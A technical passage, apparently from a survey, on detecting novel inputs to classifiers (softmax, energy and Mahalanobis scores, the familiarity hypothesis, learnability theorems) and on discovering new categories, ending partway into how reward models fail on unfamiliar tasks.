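The second row might be a photograph of a cat beside a dog, which the softmax score flags as novel but the energy score does not. The third row might be a photograph of an airplane, which resembles neither animal, and only the energy score flags it as novel.

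The overall level of the logits depends on how the network was trained, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) report in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the weights on each feature in their networks summed to almost zero across the classes, so the logits could hardly all be high or all be low. With two classes, energy would then give no information beyond the softmax probability. With many classes, it still separates an image that strongly resembles two of them from an image that resembles none.

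The third score ignores the logits and looks at the features beneath them, the activations in the network's last layer before the logits. Write f for the features of the new input, μ_k for the average features of class k, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

d(x) = min over k of (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

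Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 within each class and another, uncorrelated with it, has a variance of 9. An input three units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 9. An input three units away along the second has a squared distance of 1, because known inputs typically vary that much along that feature. This method tests whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data.

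### Accurate classifiers as detectors

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which are unrecognizable to people but still get a confident label. Researchers later proposed much more elaborate detectors.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could match them. On the standard small benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. On ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they were easier to tell apart. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99. They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied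 images and other standard techniques, and scored each input by its highest logit, with a low value indicating novelty. This classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

The finding has held up fairly well. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) still cites the correlation in its summary of the field. It adds that simple scores remain competitive and that energy looks more stable than softmax probability across networks. Most of this evidence comes from photographs.

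Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. They argue that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. This explanation seems incomplete, because calibration concerns inputs from the known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give every airplane a 95% probability of being a cat.

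### Uncertain is not unknown

In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) raised the general objection early that "uncertain is not unknown", and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. Li and colleagues turned this into a broad critique of the field. Engineers use logit-based scores to decide whether an input comes from outside the known categories, but these scores measure doubt about which known label is right. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can fix this mismatch.

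A network can be uncertain about an input even when it belongs to a known class. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good network should divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues tested whether logit-based scores could separate these photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists other problems with known classes, including unreliable labels and sparse training data. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that low-confidence mistakes on known classes, which noisy training labels can produce, have energies in the same range as inputs from unknown classes.

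Classifiers can also label unknown inputs confidently. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, using thresholds that accepted 95% of known images. With logit-based scores, those thresholds also accepted over 60% of unknown images on average. On one class of striped textures, every score they tried did about as well as chance. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it a "familiarity trap" when a new class resembles a known one so closely that the network confidently confuses them.

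One of the examples is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had 96% accuracy, but the scores failed to flag over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, which has the same task and the same three labels. The SNLI examples come from a different distribution, but they still belong to the known categories, so accepting them may be the correct behaviour.

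Detectors that use distances between features can miss new categories even when the network classifies known ones accurately. The earlier detector that barely beat chance at picking out dogs used Mahalanobis distance on features from a network that was about 95% accurate on airplanes, cats and trucks. That result alone doesn't show that the features lacked the necessary information, because Mahalanobis distance can also fail when the information is there.

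An oracle experiment by Li and colleagues distinguishes between these possibilities. They took features from four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on examples of both known and unknown images. A real detector would not have the unknown examples. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder unknown images from the known ones. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

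The experiment also showed that Mahalanobis distance leaves some of the information in the features unused. When the researchers used the unknown images to choose how many directions in feature space to keep, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know which unknown inputs will appear has no way to choose the best directions.

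### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data improved detection, but slowly. They tested a range of sizes, up to DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on images from across the internet. On unknown classes similar to those in ImageNet, the oracle's error was still over 5% with features from the largest DINOv2 model, and the best real detector did noticeably worse.

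Another proposal is to measure how uncertain the network is about its own parameters. A Bayesian neural network uses many settings of its weights, and disagreement among their predictions indicates where it lacks data. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as known examples accumulate, even though unknown classes remain as common as before. When they fitted an approximate Bayesian final layer to images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse with more training data. They extend the argument to ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, without a comparable experiment. That extension seems less certain because networks can agree about every cat and dog and still differ about airplanes, so more pictures of cats and dogs need not make an ensemble unanimous. Dietterich and Guyer expect substantial gains from ensembles only if the members learn different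 features.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on some images from outside its known classes, so that it learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees such images. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this improved detection on most benchmarks of unknown classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outside photographs used in training. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. A system that sees many altered images of known classes and few images of unknown ones could easily lose more than it gains.

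Designers can also add an explicit "unseen" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern on a larger scale in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, which compared added classes, a version of outlier exposure and several scoring methods on three sets of ImageNet classes. Most methods worked well on unknown classes that had appeared in training, but tended to do poorly on those that had not.

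Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, don't avoid these problems, because an improbable input can still belong to a known category. Li and colleagues give an example in which known and novel data come from normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known data assigns −2 the same low density as 2, although −2 is far more likely to be known than novel. Ranking inputs by this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and scores about 0.92. If the novel data had a mean of −2 instead, the terrible model would score 0.08.

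### Replies and later results

Li and colleagues show that a detector trained only on known classes cannot reliably detect every possible unknown class. It may still detect the unknown classes that a particular system encounters, but this has to be tested case by case.

Some of the bad results also come from bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which describes its findings as complementary to the critique, reports that one widely used benchmark had put a class from the training data into its "OOD" set, so a detector scored lower for correctly treating that class as familiar. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

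*CAPTA* (2026) is a more favourable case. It identifies which language model is running behind an AI agent by comparing the agent's behaviour with stored fingerprints, and it rejects agents that match none of them. In a test with 20 known models and five withheld, it detected 89.9% of unknown cases and identified known models with 94.7% accuracy, using a threshold aimed at wrongly rejecting 5% of known cases. With only five known models and 20 withheld, it detected at least 95.5% of unknown cases.

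*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) addresses the same problem for coding agents. Its detector, LIDAR, was trained with four models as examples of unknowns and reached a balanced accuracy of about 80% when tested on different unknown models. So examples of some unknown classes can help detect others, although the hamster experiment might suggest otherwise. However, the language models in the test are probably more alike than cups and hamsters are.

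### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer offer an explanation for why these scores work as often as they do, even if they measure the wrong thing. A logit is a weighted sum of features, and training gives the network features that respond to parts of the known classes, such as ears or wheels. A novel object has fewer of these parts, so fewer features become active and every logit stays low. On this account, the detector responds to the absence of familiar features and cannot register new ones.

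The first evidence is the number of feature activations above a chosen level. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of the known classes produced about ten such activations, and images of the other four classes produced about six.

A low count could still be a side effect of something else, so they also examined what lowers the logits. A logit can fall because evidence for the class weakens or because evidence against it strengthens. The second cause would be closer to detecting something new. They trained a network on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. To find the features that respond to the object and not to its background, they blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which of the network's activations changed.

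For the image with the lowest maximum logit, the loss of features that normally indicate the predicted class reduced the logit by 6.23. The other three kinds of contribution totaled 1.29, mostly from features that the class normally lacks. Across all 857 novel images, missing familiar features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

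- **The highest logit should work better than Mahalanobis distance**, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. The AUROC was 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10, and 0.732 against 0.515 on a hard version of ImageNet.
- **Hiding part of a known object should make it look novel.** Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- **Training on additional classes should improve detection**, because it gives the network more informative features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The researchers ignored the 80 extra logits when they computed the score.

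The first and third results also fit other explanations. Mahalanobis distance might do badly because of the irrelevant directions that Li and colleagues found, and richer features should help almost any detector. The breakdown of the logits is more specific evidence for the hypothesis, though it comes from one network and a modest number of images.

If the hypothesis is right, a familiar object can keep the system from detecting a new one in the same image. A photograph of a cat beside an unknown animal contains a whole cat, so the cat logit is high and the system accepts the image. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. That helps only if the object finder, which also learned from examples, picks out the unknown animal.

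The hypothesis also suggests why very broad training reduces the problem but doesn't end it. A network with features for almost everything has more ways to tell new things from old ones, but its coverage is still uneven. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 image-text models on 560 concepts. Later models did not necessarily recognise the concepts better, and models that improved overall did not necessarily improve in every category. The study measured how well models recognise concepts, not how well they reject unfamiliar inputs, but a detector built on these models would depend on the same features.

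### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when detection is possible in principle in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm trained only on known data can come as close as desired to the lowest error its hypothesis space allows, given enough data. Its rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and novel distributions under consideration.

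They first prove that, if every combination is allowed, detection is not learnable for any hypothesis space that offers more than one way to divide inputs into known and unknown. The difficulty arises when some inputs could belong to either distribution. Whether to accept them depends on how common novel inputs are in that region, and the training data contain no information about this.

A second theorem assumes that no input could be both known and novel. Detection is still not learnable if the hypothesis space, the set of rules the learner can choose from, has a finite VC dimension, every point is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many points a rule can accept. A finite VC dimension roughly means that the rules can't sort arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally have one, and in standard supervised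 learning that would normally make the problem learnable.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection becomes learnable again if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules is rich enough. Digital images are finite in number, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible versions, so this result is of little practical help. A second result assumes a bounded input space and finitely many possible known distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single rule is nearly the best both at accepting known inputs and at rejecting every novel distribution that might accompany it. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

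Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach less pessimistic theoretical results by changing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues required uniform learnability, where a sample size fixed in advance must be enough for every allowed combination. Non-uniform learnability lets the required sample size depend on the distribution, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule.

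The absence of overlap is not enough, even under the weaker definition and with no limit on the rules. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. An algorithm that sees only accepted numbers can never work out which number is the exception. The counterexample also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when a perfect rule exists. If 10% of inputs are novel, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 9% on some combination, compared with 10% for accepting everything.

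Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if there is a gap between known and novel inputs, meaning that every novel input lies more than a distance t from every possible known input, and the designer knows t. The algorithm can then accept everything within t of a training example. It will never accept a novel input, and the region it accepts will gradually fill the known region. If the known region also has a limited diameter, detection is uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without such a gap when the known or novel inputs have a sufficiently smooth density and the two sets don't overlap.

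The number of examples this method needs grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If the known inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and t is 0.1, five well-placed examples cover the interval. Covering a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would take more than 95 trillion. Real images occupy a much smaller part of their space, so practical detectors may need far fewer examples, but the calculation suggests why they measure distance between learned features instead of raw pixels. There must then be a gap between the features of known and new inputs, and the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no such gap between cats and dogs.

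### A guarantee from unlabelled data

All of these theorems assume that the algorithm has only data from known categories. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, add a second dataset, an unlabelled mixture in which some fraction α of the inputs is novel. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high probability, the detection rate will be close to the target or above it. Their motivating case is the insect survey described earlier, where biologists may have a reasonable estimate of the share of unknown species.

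The method starts with any anomaly detector trained on clean data, meaning data from the known classes alone. For a given score u, let F₀(u) be the share of clean inputs that score u or less, F_m(u) the same share for the mixture, and Fₐ(u) the share for the novel inputs. The mixture consists of the other two groups, so

F_m(u) = (1 − α)F₀(u) + αFₐ(u)

and therefore

Fₐ(u) = (F_m(u) − (1 − α)F₀(u)) / α

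Suppose that α is 10%, and that 91% of clean inputs and 82.4% of the mixture score 0.6 or less. Without labeling any novel inputs, we can calculate Fₐ as (0.824 − 0.819) / 0.1, or 5%. A threshold of 0.6 will therefore catch 95% of novel inputs and wrongly reject 9% of known ones.

Dividing by α magnifies measurement errors. If the measured share of the mixture were 82.9%, half a percentage point higher, the estimated share of novel inputs below the threshold would double to 10%. The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with 1/α². If the target is to catch 95% of novel inputs, the theorem requires about 315,000 examples in each dataset to be 95% sure of catching at least 90% when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%. These figures are conservative, and much smaller datasets often came close to the target in the experiments.

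The guarantee holds however bad the anomaly detector is, but a bad detector raises many false alarms. If its scores carried no information, catching 95% of novel inputs would mean rejecting 95% of known ones. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found false alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9%, and higher rates on images. The user must also supply α or an upper bound on it. Overestimating α keeps the guarantee for any reasonable detector, but in their tests, overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

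The most restrictive assumption is that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled mixture. A survey of one river might satisfy this for a season, but the assumption fails once a kind of object arrives that the mixture didn't contain. The guarantee therefore covers only novel inputs of the kinds already in the mixture. Liu and colleagues say it makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs to avoid detection.

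### When novel inputs are rare

A high detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of inputs are novel, and that a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 10% of known inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 9,900 are known. The detector flags 90 of the novel inputs and 990 of the known ones, so the share of correct alarms is

90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

If 20% of inputs were novel, 69% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when only 1% of inputs are novel, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% without the detector missing more novel inputs.

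Even a detector with good results can raise mostly false alarms when unknown cases are rare. If *CAPTA* kept its 89.9% detection rate and rejected 5% of known cases as unknown, but only 1% of agents used an unknown model, about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

The AUROC does not reflect this. Fang and colleagues note that it depends only on how the scores of known and novel inputs compare, so it stays the same whether novel inputs make up half the data or one in a thousand. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when novel inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of novel inputs caught. The area under this curve changes with the share of novel inputs, so it is informative only if that share is about the same in the test as it will be in use.

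Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the example, only ten of the 8,920 accepted inputs are novel, so the extra checking might be justified if missing a novel input is dangerous. But of the 1,080 rejected inputs that someone has to sort into new categories, 990 belong to old ones.

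## Grouping unknown cases into new categories

Category discovery is the task of sorting inputs like those 1,080 rejected ones into groups. The learner has labelled examples of some classes and uses what it learned from them to group a set of unlabelled inputs. He and colleagues compare it to a child who has learned to tell cats from dogs and can then separate birds from elephants.

The task has several versions. In novel category discovery, every unlabelled input belongs to a new class. This is convenient for research, but in practice all the known inputs would have to be removed first, and rejection scores can't do that reliably. In generalized category discovery, the unlabelled data can contain both old and new classes. In continual category discovery, unlabelled data arrives in batches, and the system must find the new classes in each batch without forgetting the earlier ones.

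### One method, step by step

Sagar Vaze, Kai Han and two co-workers introduced the generalized task in 2022, along with a method that researchers still use as a baseline. The method starts from DINO, an image network trained on unlabelled photographs.

The first step adapts those features with contrastive learning. The network sees two altered versions of each image, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar features. He, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *MedXplore*, which applies category discovery to medical images, write the loss for image i as

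loss = −log( e^(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σₙ e^(zᵢ·zₙ′/τ) )

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the features of the two versions, the sum runs over all the images in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is softmax again, with similarities in place of logits. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch has only two images. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second version and 0.5 to the other image, softmax gives the right pairing a probability of 98% and the loss is 0.02. If both similarities are 0.7, the loss is 0.69, and training pulls the two versions of the image closer together. For labelled images, a second term also pulls each image closer to others of its class. The network learns from the labels which differences matter, such as the shape of a beak, and which don't, such as the background.

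In the second step, the network computes features for the unlabelled images. The third step groups the images by these features with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. Labelled images stay in the cluster of their own class, so some clusters correspond to old classes and the rest are candidates for new ones.

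The last step is to choose k, the number of clusters. The baseline runs k-means with different values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on the labelled images. Accuracy falls if there are so few clusters that known classes merge, or so many that they split. This method works only if the new classes are about as broad as the old ones. For example, a network trained to separate bird species may also divide insects into narrower groups, even if "insect" is meant to be a single class.

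A popular successor, SimGCD, replaces k-means with a classifier that has one output for each old class and one for each expected new class. Labelled images train the outputs for the old classes. For each unlabelled image, the method uses the classifier's prediction for one version of the image as the training target for another version. An extra loss term discourages the classifier from assigning all images to a few classes.

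### Scoring by best matching

A new cluster has no name, so an evaluator can't simply check whether its label is right. The usual solution is to pair clusters with true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. Suppose that 200 unlabelled images come from two classes, X and Y:

| | Class X | Class Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 70 | 30 |
| Cluster B | 20 | 80 |

Pairing A with X and B with Y makes 150 images correct (75%), while the opposite pairing makes 50 correct (25%). The score is the higher of the two, 75%. Ten clusters allow over 3.6 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

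With two clusters and two classes, the better pairing always scores at least 50%, so 75% is less impressive than it looks. Very different groupings can also get the same score. Suppose another method puts all 90 Xs in one cluster but divides the 110 Ys into clusters of 60 and 50. Only one of these can pair with Y, so at most 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200 images are correct, and the score is again 75%. But each cluster contains only one class, so a person could repair the grouping by merging the two clusters of Ys, while the clusters in the table would need sorting image by image. If the two clusters of Ys were males and females, a biologist might want to keep them separate.

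The score also doesn't measure whether a category has the right name. The names X and Y come from the evaluator's labels, which the method isn't given and which don't exist in a real application. A method could name cluster A "vehicles" when it contains birds and still score 75%.

### When nobody knows the number of classes

Many published methods assume that the total number of classes is known in advance. SimGCD needs this number to set its number of outputs, and *MedXplore* makes the same assumption, although a hospital looking for unknown diseases would probably not know how many there are. Dirichlet process mixtures avoid the assumption in principle, but most work on neural networks either takes the number as given or estimates it in a separate step.

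The estimates are good when the classes are easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, He and colleagues list estimates between 95 and 103 for five of six methods, but the sixth gave 146. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, seven methods using DINO features gave estimates from 170 to 231. On a set of 196 car models, the estimates ranged from 156 to 230. With features from DINOv2, the newer network, the 2022 baseline's estimate improved from 231 to 211 on birds and from 230 to 215 on cars.

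The labels already reveal about half of the classes, so these errors are larger as a share of the new classes alone. An estimate of 231 bird species when 100 are known implies 131 new ones, which is 31% too many.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, ran SimGCD with both the true number of new classes and an estimate. They used two pretrained networks, DINO and CLIP, which learned from images with captions. The last two columns give accuracy on new classes under the usual matching:

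| Data and network | True number of new classes | Estimate | Accuracy with true number | Accuracy with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DINO | 100 | 131 | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 100 | 112 | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Cars, DINO | 98 | 132 | 44.6% | 44.5% |
| Cars, CLIP | 98 | 136 | 64.1% | 69.3% |

Surprisingly, using the wrong number of clusters did almost no harm and sometimes helped. This may be because the spare outputs take in odd images that would otherwise end up in the real groups. The matching leaves surplus clusters unpaired and counts only their members as errors, so it barely penalises having many small, useless clusters. Someone who had to examine and name the groups would notice them, since the last row has 38 too many.

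All four estimates were too high. Underestimates should lower scores more, because if a method finds 170 clusters among 200 species, at least 30 species have no cluster to pair with and score zero.

### Accuracy on old and new classes

Overall accuracy can hide a method that recognises the old classes and scrambles the new ones, so researchers report the two separately. The table compares the 2022 baseline with HypCD, a 2025 method that arranges features in a curved space suited to hierarchies. The figures come from the survey by He and colleagues:

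| Dataset | Baseline, old | Baseline, new | HypCD, old | HypCD, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 66.5% | 91.5% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 89.8% | 66.3% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | 56.6% | 48.7% | 85.3% | 93.4% |
| Cars | 57.6% | 29.9% | 93.3% | 79.2% |

Much of the progress comes from better pretrained features. The baseline used DINO, while HypCD used DINOv2. Switching the baseline to DINOv2 raised its accuracy on new birds from 48.7% to 72.3%. HypCD reached 81.8% with the older DINO, so the method matters too.

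The "new" classes in these tests are new only in that they have no labels. The internet pictures used to pretrain a network probably include most of these birds and cars. CLIP's training data may overlap with the test sets, so He and colleagues recommend testing it on data outside its training set. Results are also much lower on larger or less tidy collections. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the best method in the survey scored 82.0% on old classes and 56.5% on new ones. On Herbarium 19, which has 683 plant species with very uneven numbers of images, the best score on new species was 48.2%.

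Continual discovery is harder still. In the survey's benchmark, a system starts with labels for 70% of the classes, then receives three unlabelled batches, each of which mixes old classes with another 10% that are new. On CIFAR-100, PA-CGCD scored 87.1% on old classes and 49.0% on new ones, while PromptCCD scored 75.6% and 60.3%. SimGCD scored only 25.6%, far below the 80.1% overall it reaches in the ordinary version of the task, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the data splits and scoring differ.

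Early mistakes can also persist. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an assistant that adds a user's pets and belongings to its memory as they come up in conversation. If it mistakes a new cat for a familiar one, it stores false information about the familiar cat. It can also create a second entry for a cat it already knows, which splits the cat's history between the two entries. Hong and colleagues call this error concept fission. Their system compares new objects mainly with recent memories, since appearances change, and periodically looks for similar entries to merge.

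### Semantic mismapping

Best matching treats every cluster as unnamed. That is reasonable for k-means, but in a classifier such as SimGCD the old outputs already have names. If the training labels tied an output to a known species, any image assigned to that output gets that species' name, even if the name is wrong.

Wang and colleagues give an example with one known and one new species:

| | Truly the known species | Truly the new species |
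|---|---|---|
| Output for the known species | 7 | 46 |
| Output for a new species | 44 | 5 |

The classifier labels 12 images correctly and 90 incorrectly. But the matching algorithm may swap the two outputs and count the 90 errors as correct. Wang and colleagues call this semantic mismapping. Their alternative score keeps the names of the old outputs fixed and matches only new outputs with new classes, so assigning an image from an old class to a new one, or the reverse, always counts as an error.

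The correction makes no difference on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, and it lowers accuracy on new birds by two points at most. On Herbarium 19, however, the accuracy of SimGCD with CLIP falls from 38.3% to 12.6% on new species and rises from 64.4% to 77.3% on old ones. Accuracy on old species rises because the usual matching had reassigned 119 of the 341 old outputs to new species, which produced more correct answers overall but fewer for old species. The correction also changes the ranking of the seven methods tested, moving the second-place method to last and the sixth-place method to first.

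Some of the lost accuracy reflects real structure in the data. One method, GET, scored only 17.1% on new plants under the corrected score, yet a plot of its features showed clear clusters for several new species. A botanist could have found those groups by looking at the features, but would have no reason to look for a new species if the plants arrived filed under a known one. The corrected score is the better guide when plants arrive already filed this way.

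Wang and colleagues also changed the training to reduce these errors. One added term pushes the share of images assigned to old outputs toward the expected share, and another pushes the new outputs apart. On Herbarium 19, these changes raised SimGCD's accuracy with CLIP on new species from 12.6% to 43.6%, but lowered it on old species from 77.3% to 57.9%. They calculated the expected share from the known fraction of old-class images that had labels. When they estimated that fraction instead, accuracy on new species was 32.7%.

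In medicine, mistaking a new condition for a known one could be the worst of these errors. *MedXplore* reduced the rate of such errors from 14.5% to 0.8% on Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, by training the network to attend to small local abnormalities. However, the method was still given the number of classes in advance.

### Language models that propose and name categories

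When the data is text, a system can describe a new group in words. *MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) contains 960,438 texts, mostly news articles, in 12 languages. A classifier in each language starts with four labelled topics. Three test sets then each add two to four topics, bringing the total to between 10 and 14.

Their own method uses BERT, a small language model, and applies the same procedure to each test set. It flags the 15% of texts with the highest energy as possible members of new topics. It groups these with k-means, trying two to eight clusters and keeping the number that best separates the texts. It then takes the ten most distinctive words from each cluster as keywords. Finally, it retrains the classifier with the clusters as additional classes, using the 40% of texts in each cluster that are closest to its keywords.

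The fixed 15% is a crude choice. In French, about 65% of the texts in the first test set belonged to new topics, as one can work out from the accuracy of a classifier that never learned any. Most of the new texts therefore received an old label at first, and only the retrained classifier could correct them. In French it did so very well, but not in every language:

| Language | New topics, test 1 | New topics, test 2 | New topics, test 3 | Original topics, test 3 |
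|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 85.9% | 47.6% | 29.3% | 92.1% |
| Chinese | 57.2% | 54.8% | 35.9% | 94.4% |
| English | 45.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 90.9% |
| Japanese | 7.5% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Romanian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% |

Costache and colleagues score the clusters by comparing each cluster's keywords with the names of the true topics and pairing the most similar ones. This comes closer to testing whether a category has a sensible description. But a good cluster with misleading keywords can be paired with the wrong topic, so some of the low scores may come from bad keywords.

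They also gave the first test in French and Turkish to the large language model GPT-4o. It received the four known topics, had to find and name the others, and then labelled the texts. Its overall accuracy was 71.3% in French, against 88.9% for the BERT method. In Turkish it scored 45.4%, below even the 51.8% of the classifier that never learned a new topic. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

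The more lasting problem is that GPT-4o may not have discovered its categories from the articles. In Turkish, it immediately proposed almost all the original topics, so Costache and colleagues suspected that it remembered them from training. News sections also have fairly predictable names, so a model could guess "sport" and "economy" without reading any articles. A high score on a public dataset therefore may not mean that a model can discover a category nobody has named before, and newer models have had more opportunity to see these datasets.

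*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) uses a more careful procedure with a current model. Several language-model agents read different samples of the texts and propose named categories. Another agent merges the proposals, and an auditor then tries to place texts that no agent has seen, rating each fit from 1 to 5 or answering "none". Other agents investigate problems such as overlapping categories, and can merge, split, rename, add or remove categories. The process normally ends when the auditor can place over 85% of its sample and every category has an average rating of at least 4.

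In this system, the model that labels the full collection receives only each category's name and description, so a misleading name or description would put texts in the wrong category. Descriptions must therefore define a concept that applies to new texts, not just summarise the texts already found.

Löwe and Silcock report an average adjusted Rand index across seven public datasets that is 47% higher than the best earlier method's. The audit guards against categories that fit only the first sample. But it can't rule out that the model had already learned the datasets' categories, and it relies on a language model to judge the fit.

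### The same cases, grouped for different purposes

Even a perfect method needs some indication of which grouping its user wants. One of Löwe and Silcock's datasets, 2,974 requests to a voice assistant, has two official groupings, one with 60 categories based on what the speaker wants done and one with 18 based on general subject. They note that clustering has no single right answer, and that academic abstracts could likewise be sorted by topic, method or dataset.

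*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) tests this under controlled conditions with Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated images that vary in texture, colour, shape and number of objects, with ten categories of each. The four properties are statistically independent, so knowing that the objects are red gives no information about their shape. A method that sorted the images perfectly by colour would therefore score little more than 10% if it were evaluated on shape. The learner's only clue to the intended property is that it has labels for five of the ten categories. If those labels are colours, it should look for more colours.

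A user can also state the purpose of the grouping in words. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria (2023)* groups the same 9,532 photographs of people by action, location or mood, depending on a written instruction. The dataset had labels only for action, so a person had to label 1,000 photographs by location and mood before anyone could measure the accuracy of those groupings.

Löwe and Silcock's system accepts a description of the purpose and a range for the number of categories. One of its agents reports a fault if the categories are coherent but don't suit that purpose. When the user has no purpose in mind, a language model can suggest options. The method in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) gives a model captions of the images, prompts it for ten different criteria for grouping them, and merges any that are nearly the same. The user still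 has to decide which of the remaining criteria matter.

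## How reward models fail on unfamiliar tasks and behaviour

Someone who sees an airplane labelled "cat" can tell that the classifier is wrong. A reward model's errors are harder to spot because it returns only a number, and the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

Conditions can differ from those in a reward model's training data in three ways. The task may be new, as when a model trained on robots opening drawers has to score a robot closing one. The user may want something that the original raters didn't. Or the behaviour may be new, because a policy model in training keeps moving toward whatever scores highest. This can happen even if the task and the raters' preferences stay the same.

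### New tasks

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for a simulated robot arm. It takes two camera images and a written goal, and returns a number that should rise as the robot gets closer to the goal. Pretrained networks encode the images and the text, and the researchers trained only a small network on top. They used the same logistic loss on pairs as language-model developers do, but each pair was two moments from robot runs, and the simulator's own reward determined which was better.

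The training tasks included opening a drawer and both opening and closing doors and windows, while the test task was closing a drawer. Closing a drawer involves the same objects and positions as opening one, so the images produce familiar features and ordinary scores. Only the written goal indicates that their order should be reversed. Pairwise accuracy was 0.93 on opening a drawer and 0.51 on closing one, where chance is 0.5. Rewording the goals of familiar tasks reduced accuracy by only 0.002.

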